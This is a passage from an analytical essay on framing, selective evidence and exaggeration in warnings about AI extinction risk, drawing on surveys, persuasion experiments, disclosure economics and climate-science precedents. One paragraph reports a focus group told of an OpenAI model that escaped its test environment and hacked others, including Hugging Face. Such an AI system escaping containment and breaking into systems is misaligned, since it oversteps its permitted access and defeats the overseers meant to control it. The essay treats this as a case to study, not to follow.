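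An analogy can also leave out something that makes the danger worse. Passengers can refuse to fly, but most people have no say in whether companies build advanced AI, and a plane crash kills hundreds of people, whereas extinction would kill everyone. Even a simpler comparison, such as Geoffrey Irving's coin toss, can add an assumption, because the odds of a coin toss are known exactly and the odds of extinction are not. A speaker can avoid most of these problems by saying which part of the comparison she means, for example "I mention planes only to show how large 10 percent is."

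### Framing inside the surveys

In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about AI risk. The first group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The second estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and the third answered the first group's question with a limit of 100 years. The median estimates were 5, 10 and 5 percent, respectively.

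The 10 percent is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster, and it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, but they were assigned at random, so the wording probably made the difference. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Opinion needn't have shifted much, because a few changed answers can move such a median from 5 to 10. Still, a campaigner could double her figure without misquoting anything by choosing the second version.

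Wording also affects forecasts of dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that asking about the same definition in different ways can move the estimated arrival of human-level AI by 10 to 15 years.

Some researchers think the AI Impacts questions encourage alarm whichever version respondents get. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some asked respondents to assume machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey raised extinction with no explanation of how it would happen.

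Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied in the same article that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that they should be asked in at least one survey. In AI Impacts' later answers to critics, she says that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any that mentioned extinction, and that her team tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they understood them.

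Dietterich is right that an estimate that assumes human-level machines is conditional, and anyone quoting it should say so. But the three extinction questions, as worded, don't ask respondents to make that assumption. Van Erven's complaint also fits poorly with the results, because the only version that specified a mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest median.

In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts describes, some respondents read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before estimating the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times smaller than other respondents'. Since they got both the examples and the "1 in X" format, we can't tell which lowered their estimates.

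Grace answers that, as far as she knows, this result has appeared only once. She argues that someone with a tiny number in mind would enter 0 or 1 percent in an ordinary survey, so a misunderstanding of percentages can't easily explain a median of 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are good reasons to believe that people who wrote 5 percent meant roughly that, but they don't show that 5 percent is a better estimate than what the same people might have given after thinking about lightning.

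In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal poll of around 570 Americans, people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges. The organisers suspect that the buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable.

### Experiments on AI warnings

The largest experiments on this subject concern emphasis. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered studies run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

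The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase of 0.31 was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Reading five headlines therefore had a real but small effect. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. In one study, ratings of how serious the immediate harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction, but the drop narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the next study.

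Many critics worry about human-like descriptions of AI. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest that even a verb such as "says" may lead readers to see a chatbot as an intentional speaker. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran another experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, to test whether such language alone changes readers' views. Of their 815 American participants, 718 read neutral articles about AI in one of two styles. One version included a remark that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them" instead. The style made little or no difference to readers' views on nearly every question, including whether humans might lose control of AI.

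The remaining 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which said that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The first result is more reliable, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading but used different questions about testing. Participants' views about losing control did not clearly change. The comparison suggests that a warning's topic matters more than its style, at least after one sitting.

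*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a much larger change. Its 89 participants attended a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, whereas none of the self-described experts raised theirs and a fifth lowered it. Participants had chosen to attend, so the result may not apply to people who come across a warning by chance. It also can't show whether the newcomers' estimates became more accurate.

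Appeals to authority have done badly in some less formal tests. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, covers two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026. In the first round, Engagious told participants about warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second, it replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participants then found catastrophic risks much more plausible. But Engagious gives no sample size and also changed other parts of the script.

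The story of the hack was true, and most participants hadn't heard it, so it may have left them better informed. Whether it misled them depends on what they took it to prove. An AI system that breaks out of a test is evidence that developers can lose control of one. It is much weaker evidence on whether a future system could kill everyone, and people who treat it as a small-scale version of an extinction event have supplied several steps of the argument themselves.

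Warnings about extinction may also fail to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw the messages in sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk ranked last of the six themes. The researchers want to mobilise the public on AI safety, so they had no obvious reason to prefer this result. But they measured which messages might get people to sign a petition or contact a politician, not what the messages led people to believe. A message could exaggerate the danger in readers' minds without persuading them to act.

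### If no frame is neutral

Any short statement of a 5 percent risk must mention either the disaster or its avoidance first, and a speaker who never mentions extinction is also choosing what to emphasize. An essay in the British magazine Prospect argues that the real answer to the warnings of September 2026 concerns their framing rather than their numbers. It says that journalists have treated people in the AI industry as the natural authorities on AI's dangers, and that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening.

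Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the second point if that point is about what worries the public. They don't show whether governments will neglect those harms, as Jack Stilgoe of University College London fears in a passage quoted by Prospect. Legislatures have limited time, so they could neglect one danger even if voters worry about both.

If no wording is neutral, finding a milder way to say the same thing isn't enough to show that a warning is slanted. The spokesman could soften every sentence the campaigner spoke, and she could make each of his more alarming. Some frames are still better than others, because audiences infer something from each frame, and what they infer can be true or false.

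A speaker with enough time can give both figures: "The typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 95 percent chance that we avoid it." If she has time for only one, the better choice depends on what her listeners already believe. The campaigner's version gives a more accurate impression to people who think AI could never kill everyone, while the spokesman's version gives a more accurate impression to people who think it almost certainly will.

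## Do listeners correct for one-sided messages?

An advocate accused of picking her evidence can reply that everybody knows advocates do this, and that nobody expects a campaign group's leaflet on AI to quote the least worried experts. If readers discount a one-sided message by the right amount, it leaves them no more worried than they should be.

This defence includes two claims, one about how perfectly reasonable listeners would respond and one about how people actually do. Economists have given good support to the first, but under conditions that public debate about AI rarely meets. Experiments count against the second.

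### Why a speaker might have to reveal everything

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who knows several facts about his product. The salesman can show or conceal any of them but can't lie, and the buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, whose paper on warranties also came out in 1981.

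Suppose that the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers is 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent, and that a councillor thinks each equally likely. A campaigner has seen the result and wants his estimate to be as high as possible. She can show him the survey or keep quiet. The councillor can reason as follows:

1. If her silence told him nothing, his best estimate would be the average of the five figures, 17.2 percent.
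2. A campaigner who had seen 20 or 50 percent would do better by showing it. Her silence therefore means 1, 5 or 10 percent, which average 5.3.
3. But then a campaigner who had seen 10 percent would also do better by showing it, so silence means 1 or 5 percent, which average 3.
4. By the same reasoning she would show him 5 percent, so silence means 1 percent.

She therefore gains nothing by staying silent, whatever the survey found. In Milgrom's general proof, the salesman can always show everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. A buyer who understands this strategy must be right on average, so if he is never too pessimistic, he can never be too optimistic either.

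The argument needs several assumptions:

- the speaker says nothing false;
- the listener knows what kind of information she has, and can tell when she is holding some back;
- showing it costs her nothing, and he can take all of it in;
- he knows which way she wants to push him;
- he works through the reasoning, and she expects him to.

A warning made up of true statements meets the condition about falsehood, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Milgrom calls it extreme to assume that the buyer can detect concealment, because the buyer would have to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose product tests sometimes come back inconclusive. Such a seller can keep quiet about a bad result because buyers can't be sure whether he is hiding one or his tests were inconclusive.

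The same thing happens to the councillor if he sees an even chance that the campaigner has never read the survey. She may be silent because she has nothing to show, or because the result was 1, 5 or 10 percent. His best estimate is then

(0.5 × 17.2 + 0.1 × (1 + 5 + 10)) / 0.8 = 12.75 percent.

A campaigner who knows that the median is 1 percent can leave a listener with an estimate almost thirteen times too high, even though the listener reasons correctly.

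Correcting for bias is particularly difficult with AI because listeners disagree about which way the speaker is biased. Milgrom's buyer knows that the salesman wants a sale. But some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger, while Jacob Coxon said that insiders play it down in public. A listener who suspects exaggeration will discount an insider's warning, while one who believes Coxon will assume the danger is greater than the insider says. Both think they are correcting for selection, but at least one is making his estimate less accurate.

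Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a few facts, which is closer to the position of someone reading a leaflet. The salesman shows him the most favourable facts he has. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that every fact he hasn't seen is no better than the worst one he was shown. But to draw the right conclusion, he must know how many other facts there were.

### Three worried experts

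A hypothetical listener believes that either 60 percent or 10 percent of experts are highly worried about extinction from AI. He gives the higher figure a 20 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An advocate with a hundred experts to choose from then introduces him to three who are highly worried.

If he takes the three for a random sample, each of them is six times as likely in the worried world as in the calm one, so he multiplies his odds by

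(0.6 / 0.1)³ = 216.

His new odds are 0.25 × 216 = 54, and his belief in the worried world rises from 20 percent to 54/55, or about 98 percent.

A listener who accounts for the selection asks how likely the advocate was to find three worried experts among her hundred. She would have about sixty to choose from in the worried world and about ten in the calm world. She could almost certainly find three either way, so the introductions raise his belief only from 20 percent to 20.03 percent.

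The gap of 78 percentage points between these two listeners measures how misleading the message is. It is the difference between what the evidence would show if it were a fair sample and what it shows given how the speaker chose it. The table shows how the gap grows with the number of experts available, assuming the advocate presents three worried ones whenever she can find them.

| Experts to choose from | Belief if the listener ignores selection | Belief if he allows for it | Gap |
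|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 0 points |
| 5 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 10 | 98% | 78% | 20 points |
| 20 | 98% | 44% | 55 points |
| 50 | 98% | 22% | 76 points |
| 100 | 98% | 20% | 78 points |

The listener hears the same three experts in every row. If he knows only that advocates pick their evidence, he can't tell whether his estimate should be 95 percent or 20 percent. The defence that everyone knows advocates are selective therefore fails even for a listener who is trying to correct for it. He also needs to know how many experts the advocate had to choose from, which the message usually leaves out. If there were only five, he would be wrong to dismiss the three altogether.

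The measure depends on the listener's starting belief and on which worlds he thinks possible, so the same message can score differently for different audiences. It can also be high when the conclusion is true. If 60 percent of experts are highly worried, the careless listener ends up nearly right by luck. And the measure doesn't count what the listener lost because the advocate withheld the full tally. If she had told him that only ten of her hundred experts were highly worried, he would have become almost certain that he lived in the calm world, whereas the careful listener who heard only the three stays at 20 percent.

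### What people do in experiments

The disclosure models predict that speakers will have no reason to hide anything. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), using a simple game in which senders held private information and receivers acted on what the senders chose to show. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what they hadn't seen.

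How much the senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. This makes it harder for an advocate to defend herself by saying she assumed her audience would correct for her selective emphasis, since people in her position seem able to foresee that many won't.

Receivers may wonder why a sender is silent, but an advocate who shows three vivid cases gives them evidence to focus on instead. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied this second situation. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the side the participant had guessed, adding numbers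 from the other side only if there were fewer than three, and hid the rest. Enke explained this rule in advance, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

In one task, participants saw 150 and then 110, 150 and 110. These average 130. But the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was worth 70 on average, and the best estimate was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

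A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers with a 70 in place of each hidden one, and their mean answer was 109.8. The 74 people who had to work out what was missing gave a mean answer of 119.4, about halfway between the right answer and the average of the numbers they saw.

The same pattern held across all eight tasks. On a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the hidden numbers and 1 means ignoring them, the average was 0.49, but few people corrected halfway. About half of the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to classify them, and 87 percent of those either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. If an audience for the three worried experts split evenly between the two, half would stay at 20 percent and half would go to 98, producing an average of 59 percent that hardly anyone believed.

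Economists call this mistake selection neglect, which means treating selected evidence as if it were a random sample. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence that it also affects investment decisions, in a game where people learned from the results of others. The bias was worse when those others were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid bad projects and so leave fewer failures to see.

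### What makes people correct

Most of Enke's participants could do the necessary arithmetic. When he asked what the average of ten numbers would be if all of them were above 100, almost 80 percent answered correctly. They seem to have gone wrong before reaching the arithmetic, because they never thought of the hidden numbers.

For one group, Enke added a hint to the decision screen telling them to also pay attention to the draws the computer wasn't showing them. Median neglect fell from 0.5 to 0.1 and average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3, though some people evidently still struggled.

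People neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were more complicated. Enke compared two versions of the task in which every hidden number was 70, so correcting for them was equally easy in both. The visible numbers were all 130 in one version and awkward figures such as 104, 128 and 148 in the other. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with the awkward figures, even though people spent longer on them. A reader working through an article full of unfamiliar technical claims about AI may likewise have little attention left to consider who is missing from it.

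The evidence on whether feedback helps is mixed. Jin and colleagues found that people were not suspicious enough without feedback, which suggests that it helps. But Enke gave one group six practice tasks and told them the right answer after each, and they still neglected the hidden numbers as much as anyone else. He gave them little feedback, and it showed them that they were wrong but not why. In an earlier version of the experiment, he also let people see the different answers that others had reached from the same evidence, and they largely kept their own.

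Feedback on whether AI will cause extinction can't come in time to be useful. People can still look up a survey to check whether a warning gave them a fair picture of expert opinion, but few readers of a leaflet will.

### From the laboratory to public debate

Neglect may well be greater outside the laboratory. Enke's participants knew the exact rule by which the computer hid numbers, and he designed the task to make correcting for it fairly simple. He thinks correcting is likely to be much harder in real life. Readers of a warning about AI rarely know how its writer chose what to leave out.

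Other differences point the opposite way. In Enke's experiment, a computer with no stake in what people believed showed them whatever agreed with their own first guess, which is more like a social media feed than a campaign. People may be warier of a campaigner who obviously wants something. Still, in the negotiation study by Rogers and colleagues, the students selling land faced a buyer with an obvious interest in a low price, and a true but misleading statement deceived most of them.

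Nobody has measured selection neglect in an audience for AI warnings, so we can't assume the figure of 0.49 applies there. The experiments do show that many people fail to correct for selection even when they know the rule, have the skill and can earn money by getting it right. Anyone who defends a one-sided message by saying that nobody is fooled therefore needs some evidence that their own audience does better.

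### Does an opponent put it right?

Even if listeners don't correct for an advocate's selection, an opponent might do it for them. Suppose a spokesman for an AI company answers the three worried experts by introducing three who aren't highly worried. Such people make up 40 percent of experts in the worried world and 90 percent in the calm one. A listener who takes them for a random sample multiplies his odds by

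(0.4 / 0.9)³ ≈ 0.088.

After hearing both sets of experts, the listener has multiplied his odds by 216 × 0.088, or about 19, and now gives the worried world an 83 percent chance. That is lower than the 98 percent he reached after hearing only the worried experts, but still far above the 20 percent he started with. The two sets don't cancel because worried experts are rare in the calm world, while calm experts are fairly common in both worlds. The spokesman would need about seven calm experts to cancel three worried ones. In a dispute where calm experts were the rare ones, the spokesman would have the same advantage over the campaigner.

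He could do better by pointing out that she had a hundred experts to choose from. A careful listener would then go back to about 20 percent, and for a careless one this fact would work like Enke's hint. Competition helps most when opponents expose how the other side chose its evidence, and less when each just brings more of its own.

More speakers don't always mean more information, either. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosing information is burdensome, each speaker may reveal less if others reveal more, and the listener can end up worse off than with fewer speakers. Roughly, each speaker expects the others' information to bring the listener closer to her own view anyway, so she has less reason to take on the burden of disclosing hers. This could well happen among campaign groups, since digging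 out and explaining the full results of a survey takes work. If concealing information is burdensome instead, then under some conditions each speaker reveals more when others do.

All of this assumes that listeners hear both sides. Many people who saw Coxon's post won't have read Gary Marcus's reply. In the debate before the Iraq war, which Kaufmann studied, the marketplace of ideas failed even though critics were speaking out.

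### When the speaker gives both sides herself

An advocate can also present the opposing case herself, though she may worry that this will weaken her own. Psychologists have compared one-sided and two-sided messages for decades. Communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled the results in a 1999 meta-analysis. It covered 107 studies and 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*.

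The results depended on whether the message refuted the opposing arguments it mentioned. Messages that did were typically more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that left the arguments unanswered were sometimes less persuasive. A campaigner who says "some researchers think the danger is small" and moves on may therefore persuade fewer people than if she had not mentioned those researchers. She would probably do better to explain why she thinks they are wrong.

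*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices about how to design a message, such as whether to include the other side. The average effect of a typical choice was a correlation of about 0.10, which means that the choice accounted for roughly 1 percent of the variation in how persuaded people were. The effects were also unreliable. The ranges in which a new study's result would probably fall included both gains and losses in persuasiveness. Specifying the circumstances in more detail didn't make the effects much larger or more consistent. An advocate who leaves out the other side because she thinks including it would make her message much less persuasive is probably overestimating the loss.

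Two-sided messages may matter more to people who regard their position as a moral one. The British Psychological Society's *People on opposite sides* describes experiments in which people with morally based attitudes were normally less open to opposing views than others, but were no less open after reading a two-sided message. In a follow-up, a message that acknowledged only feeble arguments for the other side, such as that guns are bad because they make upsetting loud noises, did no better than a one-sided message. In a further study, people who opposed always wearing masks outdoors during the Covid-19 pandemic reported more openness after a two-sided message than after a one-sided one. Many people on both sides of the AI dispute also regard their position as a moral one, so these results may be relevant to it, although openness is different from accuracy.

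Nearly all of this research measures whether a message persuaded people, but a persuasive two-sided message can still mislead them. The advocate could introduce her three worried experts, mention a calm one and rebut his weakest argument. Her listeners would hear an objection and a reply, but they still wouldn't know that she had a hundred experts to choose from. To close the gap between careless and careful listeners, she has to tell them how many experts she asked and how many were highly worried.

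## Do the stakes justify stressing the worst case?

An advocate accused of dwelling on extinction can answer that nothing else would be as bad. The usual way to make this precise is to calculate an expected loss, which is the number of deaths an outcome would cause multiplied by its probability. If AI killed everyone, about 8.2 billion people would die, so a 1 percent chance of that is an expected loss of

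0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million lives.

With a world population of about 8 billion, a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction has an expected loss of 80 million lives. A 50 percent chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people has an expected loss of 5 million. A minister could therefore defend giving AI more of her attention than the likelier disaster, even while believing that extinction almost certainly won't happen. The expected loss from extinction is far larger for people who also count future generations, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

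The calculation measures how bad a danger is, but not how much anyone can do about it. A programme that cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, while one that left the risk unchanged would save none. The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. At one in a million, the expected loss falls to 8,200 lives. And if any probability, however small, is enough to justify action, someone can demand almost any sacrifice by imagining a large enough catastrophe. This objection is weak at 1 percent, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely events.

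### Ranking, planning and overstating

The argument supports ranking extinction high among the world's problems even if it is unlikely. It also supports planning for the worst case, at least where the precautions cost less than the loss they are likely to prevent. An engineer can design a dam to survive a once-in-ten-thousand-year flood without telling the town downstream that such a flood is coming.

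Stating a higher probability than one believes, however, counts the stakes twice. Suppose a campaigner believes the chance of extinction is 1 percent but tells the minister it is 10 percent because so much is at stake. The minister multiplies 10 percent by 8.2 billion people and gets an expected loss of 820 million lives. The campaigner raised the probability to account for the size of the disaster, and the minister accounts for it again by multiplying.

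The error can do practical harm. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, which is an expected loss of 246 million lives. The minister would treat the pandemic as the greater danger if she had honest figures, but the campaigner's figure leads her to put AI first and she may spend the money in the wrong place. The campaigner can cause the same mistake without inventing a number, by saying only that "some experts put the risk at 50 percent".

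A determined advocate might reply that ministers ignore 1 percent risks, so overstating this one would save lives. Suppose that it would lower the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, which is worth 1.64 million lives in expectation. A little dishonesty seems trivial beside that. But somebody might expose the overstatement and discredit other warnings, raising the chance of extinction by, say, 0.03 points. If *p* is the chance of exposure, *b* the reduction in risk if the overstatement works, *h* the increase if it is exposed, and *N* the number of people alive, overstating saves lives on balance only if

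(1 − *p*)*bN* > *phN*.

*N* appears on both sides and cancels out. With these invented figures, overstating helps if the chance of exposure is below 40 percent and does harm if it is above. The advocate therefore can't settle the matter by pointing to 8.2 billion lives, because the stakes magnify the harm from a failed exaggeration as much as the benefit from a successful one. She needs evidence about how audiences react. Even if that evidence showed that exaggerating was worthwhile, the minister would still have a false belief.

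### May the cost of error affect what scientists assert?

Philosophers of science have a more careful argument for letting stakes influence what experts say. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

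Apply this to the sentence "AI is dangerous". Let *M* be the cost of failing to warn about a real danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, a scientist who wants to minimise the expected cost should give the warning when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a danger is 99 times as harmful as raising a false alarm, a scientist should give the warning whenever she puts the risk above 1 percent. Two scientists who both put the risk at 2 percent could disagree about whether to call AI dangerous, simply because one considers false alarms more harmful than the other does.

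Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He noted that a single verdict on whether a polio vaccine is safe can't serve both a doctor treating a child and a vet treating a monkey, because the two can tolerate different risks of error. His advice suits extinction risk well, because a legislator, an AI researcher and a parent have different decisions to make. An estimate such as "I think it's about 2 percent" helps them more than the word "dangerous".

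Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts a hypothesis, that the probability has that value. Heather Douglas later strengthened his case by examining the choices scientists make during research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of rat liver, and calling the doubtful cases tumours would have raised the estimated danger. AI forecasters face similar choices, such as whether to count an odd test result as an attempt to escape human control. Jeffrey's advice doesn't remove these choices, because they come before the probability.

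But Douglas also limited the role of values. They may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, but they may not serve as evidence. The severity of extinction is a reason to investigate weak signs of it and mention them early, but not to think it more likely. So even the philosophers most willing to let stakes affect scientific judgment give no support to a campaigner who believes the risk is 1 percent and says it is 10 percent. Anyone who lets the stakes settle doubtful cases should also say so, since listeners may otherwise adjust for the same stakes again.

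### The case against simple honesty

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, the philosopher Stephen John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Roughly, he worries that many people misunderstand how science works. If they imagine that researchers never argue or rely on judgment, seeing how researchers reached a sound conclusion could make them reject it. Openness would then leave them with less accurate beliefs.

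*Lying increases trust in science* gives his worry some support. It argues that openness about good news raises trust while openness about bad news lowers it, so the surest way to gain trust at present may be to lie. It calls this a problem and recommends teaching the public that science is fallible.

Moore (2018) compares John's position with medical practice in the 1960s. In a 1961 survey, about 90 percent of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore takes the case as a reminder that experts' distrust of lay people matters at least as much as lay people's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, likewise rejects John's view as paternalism. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*,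 argues that science journalists' work exposes weaknesses in John's view. A reporter certainly has little to pass on if she can't rely on a scientist to answer her questions truthfully.

The campaigner exaggerates bad news because she thinks the minister won't act otherwise. She resembles the doctors who hid bad news from patients they thought couldn't cope with it, because she too is choosing what someone else should believe based on the effects of that belief.

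John's argument would not help the campaigner in any case. He objects to openness when it stops people from learning what experts know, but she would leave the minister believing something that no expert evidence supports. His view might even count against some sincere warnings. He is mainly interested in how the public learns from scientific institutions, and an institution should assert what it has established, whatever its members privately suspect. By that standard, a researcher with a strong hunch about extinction should hesitate to present it as a finding, although she could still offer it as her own opinion.

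### Schneider's double ethical bind

Climate scientists had this dispute decades before AI researchers did. In 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider said that scientists owe the public the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but that as human beings they also want to prevent a disaster. He said they need media coverage to win support, "so we have to offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

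His critics often left that last sentence out. The economist Julian Simon went further and attributed to him the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider replied in the newsletter of the American Physical Society in 1996, and the editor acknowledged there that the quotation was wrong. The shortened quotation is a half-truth, because every word in it is Schneider's but readers can't tell from it that he was describing a conflict he hoped to escape. Still, the full passage doesn't wholly excuse him. He wrote that scientists "have to" play down their doubts, and although he hoped to be both honest and effective, he didn't explain how they could do that honestly.

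Schneider later gave a better explanation of the bind, which was that short interviews force scientists to leave out something important. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) quotes him as saying that nobody gets enough time in the media to cover all the caveats or all the plausible threats. According to Curry (2011), in *Stephen Schneider and the ‘Double Ethical Bind’ of Climate Change*, he came to recommend that scientists use familiar metaphors, say how certain they are and how far that rests on judgment, and produce a series of longer and more technical accounts for anyone whose interest a short interview has caught. Curry, a critic of his, thinks the bind arises only for scientists who want to influence policy, not for those explaining their latest research.

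Shortly before his death in 2010, Schneider told a television audience that it would be irresponsible to leave out either the better cases or the worst ones. He said a scientist's job was only to report the risk. He then gave his own view, "I don't take 10% risks with planetary life support system", and labelled it a matter of personal values. An AI researcher could likewise state her probability estimate and then explain separately why she finds that risk intolerable, so that listeners who disagree with her values still learn her estimate.

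Simon (1996) ended his side of the exchange by asking for evidence "that false warnings of doom on balance are beneficial". He wrote in *Resources and Population* that he knew of none. An advocate of overstatement would need such evidence to show that *b* outweighs *h*.

### When the worst case became "business as usual"

Climate research also shows how a legitimate worst case can turn into a misleading forecast. To explore how bad warming might become, researchers used a high-emissions scenario called RCP8.5. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* reports that the scenario assumed coal burning would rise by 500 percent by 2100 and led to about 5°C of warming. Many people described it as "business as usual", meaning the outcome if governments did little or nothing.

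In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that this label was misleading, because the world's energy use no longer resembled the scenario. A month earlier, Hausfather and Justin Ritchie had estimated that the world was heading for roughly 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4°C to 5°C in many "business as usual" scenarios, as Axios' *Rethinking how we describe "business as usual" on climate change* (2019) reports.

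An engineer designing a sea wall could still have good reason to use RCP8.5, just as the dam's designer plans for an extreme flood. The mistake was labeling an extreme case as the expected one. In AI, saying "unless we act, this is what happens" about a scenario the speaker considers unlikely can have the same effect.

Other climate scientists saw problems with the correction. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that Ted Nordhaus, a founder of the Breakthrough Institute, had already used Hausfather's earlier argument in a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions. A post on RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, accepted dropping "business as usual" but described the change as having little substance. Mann's worry is reasonable, since 3°C is still far above the Paris agreement's targets and a reader could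 mistake "less than the worst case" for "safe". But that is a reason to explain what 3°C would do, not to keep an inaccurate label.

Nordhaus later wrote that he had stopped being a climate catastrophist because expected warming had fallen from about 5°C to 3°C, but that many scientists and campaigners had not softened their warnings. Rice (2025), in *Getting climate risk wrong*, doubts that Nordhaus ever was a catastrophist. An unchanged warning can still be honest, for example if a campaigner has since learned that each degree does more harm than she had thought. If she hasn't, and she is just as alarmed after expected warming falls by two degrees, her listeners have reason to ask what her alarm was based on.

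Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* argues that climate campaigners never needed to claim certainty. Nobody knows exactly how dangerous three or four degrees of warming would be, but that uncertainty is itself a reason to cut emissions and build stronger infrastructure. This is a proper use of the expected-loss argument because it doesn't understate how uncertain the probability is.

### Scientists who understate

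Brysse and colleagues argue that climate scientists tend to understate risks, which they call "erring on the side of least drama", though listeners may think that scientists habitually exaggerate. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In its 2007 report, the panel projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, but left out possible rapid changes in the polar ice sheets because its models couldn't predict them reliably. Soon afterwards, individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres.

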